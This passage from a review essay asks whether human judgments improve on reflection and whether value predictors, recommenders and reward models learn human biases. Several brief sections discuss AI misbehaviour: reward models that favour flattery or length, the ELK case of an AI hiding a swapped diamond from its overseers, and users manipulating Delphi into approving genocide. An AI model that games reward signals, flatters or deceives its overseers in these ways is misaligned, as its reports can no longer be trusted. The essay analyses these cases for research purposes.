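Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding the full implications of the axiom and of their own choices. They first offered 110 people, mostly undergraduates, a series of rules. Participants could either let each rule choose between gambles for them or make the choice themselves. About 85 per cent accepted each of six standard axioms. Only about 10 per cent accepted reversed versions, such as choosing C over A in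 the example above, so participants weren't just accepting every rule.

Participants then made a series of choices between gambles that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. They broke axioms they had accepted 30 per cent of the time and axioms they had not accepted 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A person or a model learning from these choices alone could therefore have learned almost nothing about which principles the participants accepted.

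Finally, the experimenters showed each participant every conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made. Participants could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing. They changed the choice to fit the rule in 47 per cent of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

That last group is hard to interpret. The most popular axiom was dominance, which requires people to choose a gamble if, for every prize, it gives them at least as good a chance as the alternative of winning that much or more. Ninety per cent of participants accepted it, and most of them broke it. When they saw the conflict, they corrected their choices 29 per cent of the time and left the conflict unresolved 49 per cent of the time. Few people could have a considered objection to better odds. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some participants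 didn't understand the conflict and that others were tired of revising, so some of these unrevised choices were probably mistakes that remained after reflection.

An online follow-up with 500 people, on the independence axiom, gives a further reason for caution. The axiom says that someone who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Participants also took a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choice of gambles as to drop the axiom (36 per cent against 17). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If violations of independence were only lapses of thought, we would expect the people best at catching such lapses to side with the axiom most often.

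Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same choices in several forms that standard theory treats as equivalent. When a student's answers conflicted, the experimenters showed the student both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. Among students who repeated the exercise two to four weeks later, inconsistencies between equivalent questions fell from 22.4 per cent of the possible total to 8.4 per cent, and circular preferences fell from 38.1 per cent to 5.3 per cent. Students weren't changing answers merely because someone had asked them to reconsider, since they changed 46 per cent of conflicting pairs but only 1.9 per cent of pairs that already agreed.

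When the students explained their revisions, they said in 45.7 per cent of cases that they had made a mistake, and in 38.4 per cent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. They reported these changes of values even though the subject was investment and the exercise took about an hour. Such self-reports are not very reliable, since a person who has just worked out what they wanted all along may describe it as wanting something new. Still, counting every revision as a corrected bias would exaggerate the amount of bias.

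Another of their results fits premise 2 less well. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a standard model of attitudes to risk and found that reconsideration reduced the variance of students' response errors by 70 per cent. It had no clear effect on average risk aversion, although that estimate was imprecise. On this measure, reflection mostly reduced the scatter in students' choices and did not shift their underlying attitude. A value predictor trained on the original choices would have averaged out much of that scatter without any reflection. So people can revise many of their judgments without having had a bias that a model could learn.

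### How the procedure affects the verdict

Four economists in Germany suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure had favoured the axioms. Sensible rules look especially attractive next to absurd ones, and participants saw no reason why someone might want to break them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore dropped the reversed rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They let everyone revise everything, whether or not their answers conflicted, and put all the choices relevant to an axiom on one screen. They also used gambles in which breaking an axiom could spare a person regret. In one of them, a single random draw determines the payment from both gambles:

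| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first also offers a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only a 38 per cent chance, so dominance favours the first. But someone who takes the first gamble has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who hates regret might choose the second gamble with full knowledge of the odds.

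With this procedure, acceptance of the axioms averaged 61 per cent and ranged from 83 per cent for dominance down to 40 per cent. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person eventually accepted the axiom and corrected the choices, and intentional if the person eventually rejected the axiom and still broke it. Of the violations they could classify this way, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. Dominance was the exception, with about equal numbers of each.

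The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked only people who had accepted an axiom to resolve violations of it, whereas Herweg and colleagues also counted people who had rejected it from the start. Including them would raise the intentional share even if people behaved the same way in both experiments. But part of the gap probably comes from what participants saw. The same person might consider a choice a mistake when shown the axiom but sensible when shown the possible regret. Neither experiment used a neutral form of reflection, and it isn't obvious what one would look like.

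### Thinking longer

A simpler procedure is to give people more time. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) tested this with 1,706 people, using reasoning problems that have correct answers. In the best-known problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some participants had to answer quickly, some had to slow down, and others worked at their own pace. Hurrying clearly made people less accurate than working at their own pace, but the evidence that slowing down helped was equivocal, and the benefit was small at best.

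A comparison of fast judgments with slow ones may therefore mostly measure how much rushing harms judgment. It doesn't show that people who judge at their usual speed would do better with more time. Lawson and colleagues point out that slow thinking can help with the Linda problem only if a person knows the relevant rule of probability. Someone who doesn't know the rule may just apply the same faulty shortcut more carefully. Likewise, if the donor never realizes that a photograph is no evidence of need, thinking about it for an hour may strengthen its effect on her.

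Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested reflection on moral judgments under conditions they hoped would favour it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and could then take as long as they liked.

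In one of the problems, 800 people will die of a disease unless someone acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. In this or a similar problem, 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the risky programme when they read about people saved, and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. Among the other participants, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect reduced the effect of the wording.

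Participants also judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people from a runaway boxcar means that one person dies. In one, a person diverts the boxcar with a switch, and in the other, a person pushes a hiker into its path. Of the participants who saw the switch first, 24 per cent rated the two acts equally good or bad, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw the push first. The instruction to reflect made participants less likely overall to rate a pair of cases equally, but the order of the cases affected them just as much as it affected those who didn't receive it.

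If these answers count as reflected judgments, framing and order effects are not unreflective biases, because people showed both after reflecting. Their reflected and ordinary judgments would contain the same error, and a value predictor trained on either would learn it. That seems a better reason to doubt that the procedure produced reflected judgments than to accept the effects. Participants in the reflective group typically spent about a minute and a half on their first trolley case, and nobody showed them how they would have answered with another wording or order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assumed, without asking them, that philosophers would reject these influences. But the short time can't fully explain the effects, because order effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had stable opinions about them.

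We also can't assume that reflection pushes moral judgments in a known direction. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat a well-known experiment. In the original, people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after solving puzzles designed to prompt reflection.

### Whether reflection has a single result

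These findings lead to the main objection to premise 2. By comparing ordinary judgments with reflected ones, the premise assumes that each person already has one reflected judgment to discover. But people might instead use reflection to find reasons for what they already thought, or they might reach different conclusions depending on where they start. In either case, there may be no fact about which ordinary judgments are wrong.

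Schwitzgebel and Cushman found some evidence of rationalisation. They asked participants whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better or worse than harming them less directly. Among philosophers who had read the version in which someone pushes the hiker, 22 per cent said that personal harm was better, compared with 32 per cent of those who had read a version with a trapdoor. The version they happened to read thus influenced a general principle that they might later use to judge other cases. People without philosophical training showed no clear effect of this kind, so skill in reasoning may help people fit their principles to a verdict that depended on which version they read. The evidence is mixed, however, because the experiment did not replicate an earlier finding that the order of cases changed philosophers' support for another principle.

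Asking people to reflect can also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was initially weak. A procedure that first records the donor's ordinary judgment and then asks her to reconsider may therefore give the child in the photograph an advantage.

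*A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on an internet forum, is about the possibility of different endpoints. A person's moral judgments might settle in one of several places depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, or they might never settle. In the hundred cases of vivid victims and larger groups, this would affect a value predictor's score. Suppose that people who first hear an argument about numbers reverse 12 of their 15 patterned choices, while people who first hear the child's story reverse only 5 of those 12. Both groups correct the 5 random slips. If the first group's final judgments are the standard, ordinary judgments are right in 83 cases and the predictor that learns the whole pattern is right in 88, so its PGR is 5 ÷ 17, or about 0.29. If the second group's final judgments are the standard, the figures are 90 and 95, and the same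 predictor, giving the same answers, has a PGR of 0.5.

One reply is that reflection should require more than a pause or a single argument. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a method called *reflective equilibrium*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person using it works back and forth among their considered judgments, revising them until they fit together. If the donor believes that need should decide who gets help and that she was right to choose the child, she has to give up or qualify one of these beliefs. Encyclopedia.com's entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, explains that Rawls would have her begin by discarding judgments that are unstable, that she holds with little confidence, or that she formed when upset.

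The first step of this method would expose some biases, such as a verdict that changes with the order of the cases, because they are unstable. But a bias that a person has held calmly and confidently for years would pass that step, and if it also fits their other beliefs, the method need not remove it. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes Rawls's considered judgments as those made in ideal circumstances and without errors, but in a disputed case we don't yet know which judgments are errors. Reflective equilibrium therefore preserves premise 2 for biases that conflict with something the person holds more firmly. It leaves open whether two people, or one person starting twice, would reach the same equilibrium.

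A more modest reply is to specify the procedure instead of looking for a single endpoint. One can then say that a judgment departs from what the person would conclude after an hour with specified arguments, using the information available that day. Ludwig and colleagues take part of this approach by fixing the time and the information. They suggest checking the result by giving a small random sample of people further information and suggestions, then seeing whether they change their choices. People who have already reached their considered view should change their choices less.

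Premise 2 then becomes an empirical claim that is true for some procedures and false for others. It was false for framing effects when people were encouraged to reflect for 15 seconds. It was true of many individual inconsistencies under Benjamin and colleagues' repeated comparisons, though not clearly of average risk aversion. But somebody has to choose the procedure, and people may reasonably disagree about that choice for moral reasons. Ludwig and colleagues' check doesn't remove this difficulty, since a dogmatist would pass it easily.

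The third reply is to call a pattern a bias only if people reject it under several different procedures. Benjamin and colleagues recommend combining evidence in a similar way. They distinguish experiments in which people revisit a choice, write down their reasons, consider an axiom, or see two versions of a question together, and regard each as a different way of approaching ideal reflection. Their own students provide slight evidence of convergence. When the students came back, their first answers matched those from the earlier session 68 per cent of the time, and their reconsidered answers matched 72 per cent.

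By this standard, premise 2 covers fewer judgments but is harder to dispute. Even violations of transitivity might not count as unreflective biases. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants usually corrected them, and circular preferences almost disappeared among the Cornell students, but more of Herweg and colleagues' participants violated transitivity intentionally than by mistake. When the procedures disagree about a pattern, a value predictor has no agreed target, and copying the ordinary judgment is not clearly an error.

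Framing effects allow a stronger conclusion, because we can show that some answers are wrong without knowing which answers are right. Suppose *r* per cent of the philosophers would choose the risky programme after reflection, and each would reach the same verdict with either wording. Since 79 per cent chose it when the wording was about dying, at least 79 − *r* per cent of those answers were wrong. Since 32 per cent chose it when the wording was about saving, at least *r* − 32 per cent of those were wrong. These minimums add up to 47 whatever *r* is, so an average of at least 23.5 per cent of answers were wrong across the two wordings. These errors are also predictable, since the wording of a question is part of a model's input.

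The calculation works for any endpoint of reflection, provided that people would give the same answer under both descriptions. The descriptions might not be equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss the suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme look better and might justify the difference. But then the effect should have been just as strong in the second such problem participants saw, and it was weaker. If the descriptions are equivalent, premise 2 is true of these judgments even if reflection has several possible results. However, the calculation gives no value for *r*, so a developer can't use it to decide which of the answers to correct.

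## Evidence that predictors learn bias from everyday choices

Training on ordinary judgments rewards a model for predicting them, including the mistakes. Premise 3 also claims that real systems can predict these mistakes, which is an empirical question. Some of the most direct evidence comes from recommender systems, which rank films, posts or products by how likely a person is to choose them. A recommender is a crude value predictor whose designers treat a click as a sign that the person wanted the item.

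Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether a recommender learns more bias when the people supplying its data choose more automatically. They studied favouritism towards one's own group. They reasoned that people show some of this bias even when they choose slowly and carefully, and more when they choose quickly, so a recommender trained only on their choices would learn the combined bias. Because recommenders pool data across users, they can also pass some users' bias on to others who don't have it.

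### Choosing films in a hurry

The experimenters recruited 981 people online, in a sample meant to resemble the US population by race, and asked each to choose four films from a list of 42. The films appeared three at a time, each with a real review and a reviewer's name, such as "Amanda A." Each name suggested a race and a gender, but the experimenters assigned the names at random, so they carried no information about the films. A reviewer counted as own-group if the name suggested the participant's race or gender.

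Some participants had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty of time, and saw a clock that counted down slowly. The others had 5 minutes, were warned that this was not much, and saw a clock that ran in milliseconds. One participant wrote afterwards that the timer was "kind of scary to be honest".

Agan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 753 white men, which made it simpler to define who shared a participant's group. From each experiment they built two ranking algorithms, one trained on the choices of hurried participants and the other on those of unhurried ones. Each was a random forest, a standard method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its ten inputs included the film's rating, the participant's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both participant and reviewer. The researchers then used both algorithms to rank films for the same participants, whose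 choices they had held back from training.

| Own-group advantage | 981 people | 753 white men |
|---|---|---|
| In unhurried choices | 0.9 or 1.4 percentage points, depending on the analysis | 0.8 points |
| In hurried choices | About 3 points | 0.5 points |
| In rankings learned from unhurried choices | About 1 place | 1.9 places |
| In rankings learned from hurried choices | 2.7 places | 3.3 places |

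The first experiment fits premise 3 well. Participants chose out-group films about 18 per cent of the time, so an advantage of 3 points is sizeable. Hurry accounted for about 2 of those points, and the algorithm trained on hurried choices was clearly more biased. It learned the pattern even though it was simple and had the choices of only a few hundred people to learn from.

The second experiment is harder to interpret. Neither advantage in the white men's choices was distinguishable from zero, and hurry didn't increase it. Yet both algorithms favoured own-group reviewers, and the one trained on hurried choices favoured them more. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over cases with the same recorded features, which removes noise that can hide a small difference in the raw choices. They simulated clicks with a true gap of 1 percentage point between two groups. With 50 observations,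 a test for a gap gave an average p-value of 0.42 on the clicks and 0.09 on an algorithm's predictions of them.

But predicting the clicks adds no information about the people who made them. In a linear model like the simulated one, the gap between the groups' average predictions equals the gap between their average clicks, and only the spread around those averages shrinks. A gap that arose by chance would therefore look just as convincing as a real one. The algorithms in the second experiment did place out-group reviewers lower, which matters to anyone using them, but the participants may have had no bias for them to learn. A small dataset can thus give a predictor a bias that the people it learned from don't have, and this bias, unlike one that people share, would tend to shrink with more labels.

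A third experiment tested what happens when people choose from a biased ranking. All 757 participants were white men in a hurry. Some saw the films in random order, and the rest saw them in the order produced by the algorithm trained on hurried white men's choices. That algorithm ranked films with own-group reviewers 8.3 places higher on average, about the same effect as a film being in the participant's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in choices was under 1 percentage point with the random order and roughly 4 points with the algorithm's. Some of this may reflect trust in the ranking, since the instructions described it as a guess at what the participant would like most. Either way, a system trained on these new choices would learn from more biased data than its predecessor did. A value predictor could have the same effect if it selected the options that people then judged.

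It isn't certain that the favouritism was an unreflective bias. Agan and colleagues call slower choices people's preferences only for convenience, and they accept that nobody can establish a person's "true" preferences for certain. Fifteen minutes with a list of films allows little reflection, and Lawson and colleagues found that slowing people down did little for their reasoning. The experimenters also didn't ask whether participants would disown the influence of a name. Most people probably would, though some might defend it by saying that a reviewer like them is likely to share their taste. Agan and colleagues answer that this reason would apply equally to unhurried choices, and in the first experiment the name had less influence on those.

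The effect of hurry on choices appeared in one experiment and not in the other, so it needs replication. Agan (2025) planned a new online experiment with 1,600 white men, half with a five-minute limit, in a registry entry also titled *Automating Automaticity*. A week later Agan added a second experiment of the same size with a one-minute limit, because the researchers didn't know how little time would make people feel rushed. Each experiment can reliably detect an effect of 2.1 percentage points, the size of the original effect, but could easily miss a smaller one. The registry lists no results from either experiment.

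### News Feed and People You May Know

Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook algorithms to see whether the same thing happens at scale. News Feed ranks posts from a user's existing friends, and People You May Know ranks potential new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people described themselves as more deliberate when deciding whether to add a friend than when reacting to a post, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on a combined index. If automatic behaviour leads to biased algorithms, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

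In the US audit, 662 people logged in to Facebook during a video call and shared their screens. Interviewers recorded the apparent race of the person behind each of the first 60 posts in the feed, and participants rated how much they wanted to see that person's posts, from 1 to 7. Of these participants, 436 went through their first 60 People You May Know suggestions in a similar way. Agan and colleagues then repeated the audit with 200 people in India, defining groups by religion, Hindu or Muslim, instead of race.

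| Own-group advantage in ranking | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States (race) | 1.19 places (standard error 0.21) | None detectable (−0.24, standard error 0.22) |
| India (religion) | 1.11 places (standard error 0.40) | None detectable |

The News Feed figures compare posts that participants said they wanted to see equally. In the US audit, wanting to see a post more by one standard deviation raised it by 1.69 places, so coming from someone of the user's own race raised a post about as much as a 0.7 standard deviation increase in wanting to see it. Participants themselves rated own-group and out-group posts about equally. Those ratings seem fairly honest, because participants didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 whom the researchers asked to guess its purpose mentioned race.

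The audit gives much weaker evidence about where News Feed's bias came from. The researchers didn't have access to Facebook's training data, so they recorded the last ten posts that each of about 100 participants had reacted to or commented on. Of these, 59.9 per cent came from the participant's own group, compared with 50.5 per cent of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7 per cent of the posts participants most wanted to see. Agan and colleagues take this as a sign that users' habits add to the feed's bias. But 60.1 per cent of all the posts from people in the US audit came from the participant's own group, so the share among recent reactions doesn't on its own show that users favoured their group when they reacted or commented.

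Friendship could also explain part of the gap. Own-group posts still ranked higher when the researchers excluded family members' posts, but close friendship may affect likes much as family ties do. Someone might "like" everything her best friend posts while admitting that she could have skipped a particular post. If close friends tend to be of the same race, a feed that learned from her likes would favour her own group. She might well defend those likes on reflection, as the father defended paying for his daughter's piano lessons.

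The comparison between the two algorithms is imperfect in other ways. Reacting to a friend's post and choosing a new friend differ in how automatic they are, but also in their stakes and much else, and nobody outside Facebook knows how the algorithms use the data. The ratings also differed, since for People You May Know participants rated how familiar each person was, and one can recognise a former colleague without wanting to befriend him. Adjusting for these ratings isn't what removed the gap, because the raw positions were also nearly equal, averaging 30.4 for own-group suggestions and 30.3 for the others. However, the out-group suggestions had slightly more friends in common with the user (24.4 against 21.9). If Facebook moves people with more mutual friends up the list, equal positions could hide some favouritism towards the user's own group.

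Both audits also examined only the order of the first 60 items, so they would miss a bias in whom Facebook suggests in the first place. In India, the smaller sample could not rule out an advantage of up to about 0.8 places in People You May Know. The audits are good evidence that a system built on everyday behaviour can produce results that differ systematically from what its users say they want, but only suggestive evidence that automatic behaviour is the cause.

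Agan and colleagues propose two fixes. A platform could collect explicit ratings from a small sample of users, learn where behaviour differs from those ratings, and correct its other predictions to match. Alternatively, if it records two kinds of behaviour and one is more automatic, it could learn how they differ and extrapolate beyond the more deliberate one. In the first film experiment, the own-group advantage fell from about 3 points to about 1 when people had time, and extending that change by half would bring it to zero. But we can't tell from the choices whether zero is the right target, because that depends on how much of the remaining favouritism people would endorse. This is an instance of what economists call the inversion problem, the difficulty of working back from behaviour to what a person wants.

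### When a value and a surface feature coincide

A value predictor can also learn the wrong rule from sound choices. Suppose a donor always gives to whoever is in greatest need, and in every case so far the neediest person also had the most vivid story. Her choices fit a rule about need and a rule about vividness equally well, so a model might learn the rule about vividness.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn rules based on deep values, which people want to have on reflection, or on shallow preferences, which people merely have. The distinction draws on Frankfurt's account of desires about desires. Their 11 deep values include avoiding harm, correcting past errors and respecting tradition. They paired these with surface features of AI assistants that crowdworkers had judged to be shallow, such as formal or informal address.

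In one trial, a user repeatedly chooses between AI assistants for legal work. The value and the surface feature go together in every example and come apart in the test:

| | Option with the preferred value | Option with the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the left) | Avoids harm, gives frequent updates | Corrects past errors, gives few updates |
| Test question | Avoids harm, gives few updates | Corrects past errors, gives frequent updates |

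The model gets 5, 20 or 40 examples and then predicts which option the user would pick in the test. It has followed the value if it predicts the assistant that avoids harm, and the surface feature if it predicts the one with frequent updates.

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave 12,000 such questions to each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and obtained about 105,000 usable answers. On average the models followed the value 30 per cent of the time. Scores ranged from 23 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, all below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller models of the same family, although they did better in two of the five pairs. The models followed tradition more often than any other value, about half the time.

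The experimenters then changed the prompt on a smaller set of questions. When they told the models to go by the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences, the average rose only to 33 per cent. When they asked for a short explanation before the answer, the average fell to 25 per cent, and the explanations often mentioned the surface features.

How much this shows about premise 3 depends on the benchmark's examples, which were ambiguous by design. If two rules fit every example equally well, forty examples should leave the odds between them unchanged. The scores barely changed, at 31, 30 and 30 per cent for the three numbers of examples. The benchmark therefore measures which rule a model already leans towards, and these models leaned towards the surface one. Premise 5 needs models to lean the other way. An actual value predictor would also face less helpful labels than the benchmark's,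 because in the hundred cases of vivid victims and larger groups, each ordinary judgment slightly favours the vividness reading.

Following the surface feature wasn't necessarily an error. The task was to predict a particular user's choices, and a user who has chosen frequent updates forty times may simply like them. If she would still like them on reflection, she has no bias to correct. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-based answer is not always the reasonable one. When they checked their materials with people, participants who were given a user's values predicted the matching choice 91 per cent of the time. But those participants didn't have to infer the values from ambiguous choices, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 30 per cent.

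The result with the explicit instruction is more troubling, because the models were told to defer to values and still mostly followed shallow preferences. They could apply a value when somebody named it, scoring 95 per cent on the check where people had scored 91. But they seem to have been unable to work out from the choices which value was involved. Merely telling a value predictor to look past people's shallow preferences might therefore help very little.

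Pairs of models also gave the same answer on 74 per cent of questions, compared with the 58 per cent expected if each model independently followed the value 30 per cent of the time. Comparing several models' predictions would therefore often fail to reveal that all of them had followed the surface feature.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published results for models released in 2026. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the low scores may be related to models' poor performance on other tests of abstraction, such as the ARC puzzles. Models have since become far better at those puzzles, so the 30 per cent figure may be out of date. It's hard to guess whether it would now be higher or lower, though, because neither greater size nor explicit reasoning helped the models tested.

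### From examples in a prompt to training

The models in the benchmark only read the examples, and their weights did not change. Developers train a value predictor on many comparisons, which might teach it to look beyond surface features, but the record of reward models is not encouraging. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites research in which trained reward models favoured length, certain keywords or flattery regardless of the answer's quality. One reason it gives is that a limited set of preferences can fit several wrong rewards as well as the true one, the same problem as with the donor.

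*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the failure in causal terms. Standard training lets the predicted reward depend on features that don't determine how good an answer is, such as length or style, as well as on those that do. In a robust reward model, changing only the length or style would not change the score.

This description assumes that length has no bearing on the true reward. But people comparing answers in a hurry may prefer the longer one because it looks thorough, so a reward model could favour length because good answers happen to be longer, because the labels are biased, or both. If good answers just happen to be longer, developers can add comparisons in which the shorter answer is better, and people's labels will correct the model. If people favour long answers even when they are no better, this remedy can backfire, as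 with the extra dilemmas about vivid victims. The benchmark isolates the case where the labels are sound and the model takes a shortcut, while the film experiment was meant to isolate bias in the labels. Only biased labels lead to the copying that premise 3 describes, but the two cases can look identical from the outside, and a value predictor may have both problems.

### A model trained on moral verdicts

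Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, is more literally a value predictor. They trained a language model to give a moral verdict on a situation described in a sentence. The training data consisted of about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from several datasets, including part of ETHICS. These judgments came largely from crowdworkers in the United States, so Delphi usually answered ordinary questions of manners and decency as one of them would.

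Critics objected that systems like Delphi turn one group's opinions into pronouncements about right and wrong. Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that described people's moral judgments rather than prescribing them. They acknowledged that it reflected its annotators' culture and said that nobody should use it for moral advice. This defence of the project is reasonable, but it also implies premise 3, because a good description of annotators' judgments will include whatever biases the annotators share.

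Some of Delphi's bad verdicts, however, did not come from its annotators. Members of the public got it to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. Very few annotators would have agreed, so Delphi seems to have used the cheerful wording as a shortcut. Other bad verdicts probably came from the text the underlying model was trained on before it was trained on any moral judgments, since language models can have moral biases of their own.

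### Why human errors may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues say one weakness of their setup is *imitation saliency*, meaning that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated a small model's errors. The film experiment makes this more plausible. Its random forest could learn a preference for own-group reviewers from ten inputs, without any training on text. A language model has been trained on what people write when a vivid story moves them, and on psychologists' descriptions of the effect. It doesn't have to learn this preference from the labels, which only have to indicate that the developer wants it predicted.

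The difference could be large. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, 15 of the 20 mistakes follow a pattern. If a small model had supplied the labels, and ten of its patterned mistakes depended on quirks that the student couldn't anticipate, the student would copy only the other five. It would be right in 95 cases, for a PGR of 0.75. A student that understood its supervisor well enough to copy all 15 patterned mistakes would be right in 85, for a PGR of 0.25.

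Saliency should also affect when the student starts copying the supervisor's mistakes. If the student already represents those mistakes internally, it may copy them sooner, and a developer would have less time to stop the training.

Value prediction should fall somewhere between the ordinary experiments and the one in which every question stated the supervisor's verdict, but nobody knows where. An experimenter could narrow the range by training the strong student to predict the weak supervisor's answers on unrelated subjects before running the usual test. If PGR fell steadily as the student got better at predicting its supervisor, the published figures would overstate the PGR to expect from human labels. If PGR hardly fell, the difference between the experiments and value prediction would matter less than it seems to.

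## Whether models already represent what people would endorse

Premise 5 is that a capable model already represents the reflected verdict, so training only has to elicit it. Any remedy that adds no new labels depends on this premise. If a model does not represent what the donor would conclude on reflection, labels that record only her first choices are unlikely to teach it.

### Pointing to a concept

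*Elicitation* means getting a model to use something it has already learned, which takes far less information than teaching it something new. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one rule among about a thousand, and several dozen can do it even if a fifth of the answers are wrong at random. Burns and colleagues found that, on many language tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on thousands. Results were worse when a weak model had labelled the examples.

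The experimenters also tested whether the models' internal representations contained the right answers. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal representation without changing the model. Probes trained on correct labels were right 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 82 per cent for models fully fine-tuned on correct labels. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe then trained on correct labels reached 78 per cent, noticeably better than the answers models gave after naive fine-tuning on weak labels. So a model trained on flawed labels can represent the truth more clearly than its answers suggest.

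This is good laboratory support for premise 5, but the experimenters needed correct labels to find the representation, and a developer with only ordinary judgments has no such labels.

Burns and colleagues plan to rely on a concept such as honesty and postpone the philosophical problems of human values. That suits their purpose, since an honest report on whether some code is safe is useful whatever people conclude about favoring family. A value predictor can't postpone those problems, because it needs a concept of what people would endorse.

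### Reporting the answer or simulating the labeller

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard account of how elicitation can fail. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted pictures people like. One plan might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the pictures correctly, the system has to keep track of the swap, so in some sense it represents that the diamond is gone. The developers therefore add a question-answering component, called the reporter, and train it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

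Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the model has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. They give different answers only when the person would be wrong.

If the labels contain systematic mistakes, the human simulator does better in training than the direct translator because it copies them. Christiano and colleagues think a learning method that already favoured the direct translator could still learn it despite a few mistakes. For instance, if the method needed 10,000 examples, it could clearly tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The rate of systematic mistakes in the hundred cases of vivid victims and larger groups is much higher, at 15 in 100.

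With values, one candidate model predicts what the donor says now and the other predicts what she would say later. Both are facts about people, and there is no separate fact, like whether the diamond is in the vault, for either model to get right. This weakens the reason to think a language model knows what people would endorse on reflection. The vault system has to track the diamond to predict what the camera will show, but a language model can predict most of what people write about charity by tracking their ordinary reactions. It needs the reflected verdict only where someone has written one down, as in an apology, a debate in which one side gives way, or an essay that starts from a gut reaction and argues against it.

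In another respect, values are the easier case. ARC, the research centre that published the vault problem, describes its core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's, whereas a reflected judgment is already in human terms. A model that can simulate the donor's first reaction could presumably also simulate her reaction to an argument. That takes more steps than predicting the first reaction alone, so training may favour predicting only the first reaction. But "help whoever needs it most" is a simpler rule than the same rule with an exception for photographs, so it isn't clear which verdict would be easier for a network to learn.

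Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to unambiguous questions about the world, such as whether a diamond is still in a room, and don't rely on a model to represent what people would ultimately endorse. For values, they sketch a chain of delegation. A person uses the AI's honest answers to choose which possible version of themselves, a day from now, they most trust to decide. That future self chooses a successor in the same way, and so on until someone is wise enough to judge the far future. The AI mostly has to keep people safe and preserve their options until they work out what they want. Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to predict in any detail what the distant delegates will think.

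That requires much less of the model than premise 5 does. However, a value predictor that must choose today between the child in the photograph and the larger group can't wait for the delegates.

The same proposal shows why a person's later opinion can be the wrong target. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person sincerely decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A model that predicted this decision perfectly would only have predicted that the advertisement worked. Christiano and colleagues suggest considering all the other advertisements the person might just as happily have watched. After almost all of them, the person would think the paperclip plan was bad. A value predictor might likewise average over many ways the person's reflection could go, but it would then have to represent all of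 them.

### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

Models are trained on a lot of moral argument, so one would expect them to represent more than people's first reactions, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides some evidence that they do. The study gave six models 1,296 prompts, three times each, about someone who witnesses a crime and knows who committed it. The prompts varied the type of crime (assault, burglary or fraud), its severity (four levels), and the culprit's relationship to the witness, from stranger to family member. Each prompt asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or whether the model itself would.

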